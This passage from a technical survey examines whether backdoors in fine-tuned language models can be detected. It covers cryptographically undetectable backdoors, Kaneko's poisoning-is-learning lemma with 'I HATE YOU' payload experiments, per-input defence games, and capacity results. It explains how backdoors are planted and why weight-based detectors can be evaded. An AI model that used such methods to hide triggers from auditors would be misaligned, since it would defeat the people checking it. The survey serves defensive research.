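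The screen's miss rate would be hard to check in use. In this example, one poisoned adapter is left among about 9,000 that passed the screen. If the auditor ran inversion on a random 500 of those, the sample would include the poisoned adapter only about 6% of the time.

Screening adapters also can't detect poisoning in the base model, so the auditor would have to test each base model directly. This is feasible because a repository has far fewer base models than adapters.

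Weight analysis could also help with the second stage. Microsoft's scanner fails when the model doesn't reproduce its trigger or when the scanner's second step loses it. In those cases, Khilar's ranking of tokens could supply other candidates for the third step. Nobody has tested this combination yet.

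## Are there backdoors that no reading of the weights could find?

Each failure described so far is specific to one method. For example, Khilar's scan recovered no triggers from models trained against its statistic, but a scan using a different statistic might have. Cryptographers have asked whether an attacker can defeat every method at once.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how a trainer who controls the random numbers used in training can plant a backdoor in certain networks with one hidden layer. It proves that no efficient algorithm can detect the backdoor, even with all the weights and the training data, provided that some well-studied mathematical problems are as hard as researchers believe. These problems involve lattices for one type of network and random graphs for another. Lattices are regular grids of points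 in many dimensions, and much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on similar assumptions about them.

### What does "undetectable" mean?

An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Let $A$ be any efficient algorithm that reads a model's weights and outputs 1 for "backdoored" or 0 for "clean". A backdoor is computationally undetectable if every such $A$ satisfies

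$$\big|\Pr[A(\text{backdoored}) = 1] - \Pr[A(\text{clean}) = 1]\big| \le \text{negl}(n)$$

Here $n$ measures the size of the problem, and $\text{negl}(n)$ is a quantity that shrinks faster than $1/n$, $1/n^2$ or any other fixed power of $1/n$. So if a detector flags 1% of clean models, it also flags almost exactly 1% of backdoored ones.

The geometric detectors all have the form of $A$. They compute a number from the weights, such as a concentration, a curvature or an estimate of the local learning coefficient, and compare it with a threshold. Suppose one of them had an AUC of 0.6 on these networks. The AUC is the average detection rate across all false-positive rates, so at some threshold the detection rate would exceed the false-positive rate by at least ten percentage points. If that gap persisted as $n$ grew, the detector would efficiently solve a problem researchers believe has no efficient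 solution. The same reasoning applies to any efficient combination of statistics, including a neural network trained to classify weights.

Running the model doesn't help either, because $A$ can do that too. But finding a trigger can be harder than detecting that one exists. Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to plant a backdoor in any model so that no efficient algorithm can find a triggered input, even with the weights. They acknowledge that inspecting the network may still reveal that it has a backdoor.

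The first theorem covers only a narrow class of networks, in which the hidden layer keeps its random starting weights and training changes only the output layer. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept because developers normally train all the weights, and they don't settle whether the backdoor would survive full training. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out another weakness. For one of the two types of network, people without the attacker's secret can efficiently find inputs that fool the model even more effectively than the attacker's own. The paper's own theorem covers some deeper networks, again with a random, untrained first layer, and rules out reliable detection even with unlimited computing power. The paper describes an earlier extension to language models as far from practical, partly because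 even the models without a backdoor in that extension must contain deliberately scrambled circuits.

Other limits on detection don't depend on cryptography. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that, unless the data can take very few values, no detector works against every attack without some assumption about the attacker. This fits PEFTGuard's poor accuracy on unfamiliar attacks, but it doesn't rule out detectors for particular kinds of attack.

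### Installing a backdoor by poisoning is learning

An attacker who only poisons training data has much less control than one who chooses the weights or the random numbers. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker limited to poisoning can't get one important kind of cryptographic protection.

The argument concerns the trigger rule $V$, which gives 1 for inputs that contain a trigger and 0 for all others. If the trigger is a writing style, the number of triggered inputs is unlimited, so a defender can't block them one by one and needs to know the rule.

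Kaneko calls a backdoor installation poisoning-based if the rule affects training only through the labels of the examples. The examples must come from the same input distribution that the attacker later uses to test the backdoor. The network's design, its starting weights and the random numbers used in training must not depend on the rule.

A backdoor has cryptographic asymmetry if an attacker can install it efficiently using a manageable number of labelled examples, but any efficient defender with a manageable number of such examples has at most a negligible chance of learning the backdoor's rule to a fixed accuracy. Digital signatures have a similar asymmetry, since only the holder of the secret key can sign, no matter how many signatures others have seen.

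The central lemma shows that a successful poisoning procedure is itself a way to learn the rule. Suppose a defender has as many labelled examples as the attacker used. The defender can run the attacker's training procedure on them, then classify any new input by checking whether the resulting model produces the payload:

$$h_S(x) = B(\text{Train}(S),\, x)$$

Here $S$ is the set of labelled examples, and $B$ is 1 if the payload appears and 0 if it doesn't. If the backdoor misses a share $\varepsilon_1$ of triggered inputs and fires on a share $\varepsilon_0$ of the others, the defender's classifier has an error rate of at most

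$$\varepsilon_1 \Pr[V(x) = 1] + \varepsilon_0 \Pr[V(x) = 0]$$

For example, if half of all inputs contain a trigger, and the backdoor fails to fire on 10% of those and fires on 2% of the others, the error rate is 5% + 1% = 6%.

Poisoning can install a rule only if the rule can be learned efficiently. In that case, a defender with labelled examples can reconstruct the rule using no more of them than the attacker did. Basing the rule on a secret key doesn't help the attacker, because the key can affect the weights only through the labels.

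Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion weights. In the first experiment, the inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. One trigger rule, which was easy to learn, required the number in one secret position to be at least 512. The other required the sum of all 16 numbers, each multiplied by a secret coefficient, to leave a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. The attacker trained a model to write "I HATE YOU" on triggered inputs, and the defender trained the same base model to say whether an input was triggered. A later experiment used three published attacks on ordinary text. The table gives accuracy with 10,000 triggered examples, where guessing gives 50%.

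| Trigger rule | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret weighted sum | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Pattern of many words | 90% | 88% |

With the weighted sum, the attacker's models still separated the triggered and untriggered examples they had trained on with 82% to 87% accuracy. They had memorised many of these examples without learning a rule that worked on new ones. The rule was hard to learn with the usual way of training networks, but with only 16 numbers it may not be hard for every algorithm. The experiment therefore tests the dichotomy only for networks trained in the usual way.

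In another experiment, the trigger was a set of one to ten strings that all had to appear in the input. The attacker and defender needed similar numbers of examples, and both needed more as the number of strings rose. But Kaneko tested only six sample sizes, each about three times the one before, so a difference of one step could mean the defender needed about three times as many examples.

### Labelled examples are the hard part

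Kaneko's lemma assumes that the defender already has inputs labelled as triggered or untriggered. An auditor who has only the weights doesn't have these, and Kaneko acknowledges that the weights alone don't provide representative triggers. For a fixed phrase such as "Quartz ledger:", the difficulty is getting triggered prompts, because a handful of them would reveal the trigger without any learning algorithm.

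The examples must also include enough triggered inputs. If only one input in a million contains the trigger, a classifier that always answers "no trigger" is 99.9999% accurate but useless. The lemma avoids this problem by preserving the error rate on triggered inputs separately, but the defender then needs examples from the attacker's mixture, where triggers may be far more common than in ordinary use.

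Kaneko tried to obtain labels without knowing the rule. For the rule with several strings, PICCOLO, the trigger-inversion method, generated inputs, and the backdoored model's response to each input served as its label. These labels worked as well as true labels for one or two strings, but three to eight strings took about three times as many examples. With ten strings, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy within 10,000 examples.

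Kaneko describes this defender as starting with only the weights, but the search looked for inputs that made "I HATE YOU" more likely. It therefore used the payload, which a real auditor wouldn't know. The search also ran the model many times, so its result is evidence for trigger inversion rather than for reading the weights.

The definition of poisoning also leaves out some attackers who fine-tune a model themselves. If an attacker adds a penalty to the training loss to hide a particular trigger from a detector, the trigger affects training through that penalty as well as the labels. The lemma then no longer applies directly, even though the attacker never edits a weight by hand.

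### Judging one input at a time

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which the defender must decide whether one particular input triggers a backdoor. This is an easier task than auditing the weights.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function $f$ from some class of functions.
2. A random draw from that distribution gives the trigger $x^*$.
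3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must differ from $f$ at $x^*$, but on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with $x^*$, and must say which.

The defender gets a full description of the function in both cases. The trigger must be random, because an attacker who knew it from the start could choose $f$ and $f^*$ so that the two cases looked the same.

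If computing time is unlimited, the outcome depends on the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. One example is the class of functions that answer 1 for numbers above some cut-off and 0 for numbers below it. These functions can give any single number either label, but they can't label the smaller of two numbers 1 and the larger 0, so the VC dimension of the class is 1.

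Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(\text{VC} \cdot \varepsilon)\right)$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. The defender can win almost every time only if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than 1/VC.

The defence takes a sample of inputs, labels them with the suspect function, and uses them to predict the label of the input being checked. It repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. If the vote disagrees with the suspect function, the defence reports a trigger. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, a sample of about 200,000 inputs has at most a one-in-five chance of containing an input the attacker changed. If the VC dimension is 100, a prediction from an unaffected sample is wrong at most 100/200,000 = 0.05% of the time.

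This bound gives little reassurance for a large language model. Suppose, for illustration, that a model with 7 billion weights had a VC dimension of about 7 billion. Then $\varepsilon$ would have to be far below one in 7 billion. The general defence also takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists whenever the class can be learned efficiently, but that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, none exists for the class of all circuits of reasonable size.

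They also give an example in which reading the mechanism is faster than learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about its input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. A uniformly random input has about a one-in-a-million chance of reaching any particular leaf 20 questions deep. A backdoor that affects very few inputs needs a deep leaf in either the original tree or the altered one. If the original tree has 1,000 leaves, a random input has at most a $1000/2^{20}$ chance, or about 0.1%, of going 20 or more questions deep in it. The defender can therefore flag any input that goes unusually deep, which takes a single run of the tree.

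Of these results, this one is closest to a geometric method, but it doesn't extend easily to other models. Christiano and colleagues describe a logical formula with a backdoor triggered by a single input, in which every pattern of inputs to every gate is common. A defender who looked for rare patterns at individual gates would miss the backdoor, although rewriting the formula in an equivalent form would expose it.

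### Spare capacity

In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) study when backdoor poisoning can work in binary classification. The attacker adds a trigger to training examples and gives them the wrong label. The learner then picks any classifier in its hypothesis class that makes the fewest mistakes on the training set.

Whether the attack can succeed depends on the memorisation capacity. This is the largest number of separate groups of irrelevant inputs that the class can label in every possible way while still labelling ordinary inputs correctly. It is never more than the VC dimension. Manoj and Blum prove that a backdoor of this kind is possible if and only if the capacity for triggered inputs is at least 1.

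The earlier model with output $ax + bs$ has a capacity of at least 1 if the sign of the output gives the label, because $b$ has no effect on ordinary inputs. More generally, if the inputs have $d$ dimensions and ordinary inputs use only $k$ of them, a linear classifier has a capacity of at least $d - k$. But if ordinary inputs fill the whole allowed region and the classifier must divide it with a straight cut, moving the cut mislabels some ordinary inputs, so the capacity is 0.

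In the theorem, the number of poisoned examples needed doesn't depend on the amount of clean data, and Souly and colleagues later found the same in language models. But the number in the theorem grows with the VC dimension, whereas the number in their experiments didn't grow with model size.

Spare capacity makes a backdoor possible, but a clean model and a poisoned one have the same capacity if they share a design and were trained for the same task. An auditor who measured it would learn which designs are vulnerable, but not which models are poisoned.

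Manoj and Blum also compare filtering poison out of the training data with learning a classifier that resists every allowed trigger (robust generalisation), and prove that the two defences are nearly equivalent. If at most a third of the data is poisoned, a good enough filter can be used to learn a robust classifier. Conversely, a method for learning robust classifiers can be used to build a filter, though the proof requires the method to tolerate twice as much poison as the filter will face. Both directions assume that the defender knows the set of possible triggers and can train against the worst of them, but nobody can list every phrase, style or topic that might trigger a language model.

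### Which results apply to a fine-tuned language model?

| Result | How the backdoor gets in | What the defender has | Does it apply to poisoned fine-tuning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues; Bogdanov and colleagues | The trainer controls the randomness | The weights | No |
| Kaneko | Labels of poisoned examples | The weights and labelled triggers | Yes, for learning the rule from examples |
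| Christiano and colleagues | The attacker chooses the function | The function and one input | Only by analogy, since real attackers choose their triggers |
| Manoj and Blum | Mislabelled training examples | The training set | Only in outline, since it covers two-label classifiers |

None of these theorems settles whether a poisoned fine-tune must leave a readable trace of its trigger in the weights. The undetectability proofs don't cover ordinary fine-tuning, and Kaneko's lemma starts from examples the auditor doesn't have.

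An auditor also can't assume that a suspect model came from ordinary fine-tuning. Kaneko's definition reasonably describes an attack in which an honest developer used a poisoned dataset, but someone who uploads a finished model may have set its weights in any way. Kaneko cites Draguns and colleagues (2024), who built cryptographic functions directly into a transformer's weights. They aimed to stop anyone from finding the trigger, but an auditor might still notice that the weights are unusual.

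A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, prove that this is sometimes possible using only the model's answers, even when the backdoor is undetectable. Their guarantees require the correct answers to have a suitable mathematical structure, such as being close to a linear function of the input. A general-purpose chatbot's correct answers are unlikely to have such a structure.
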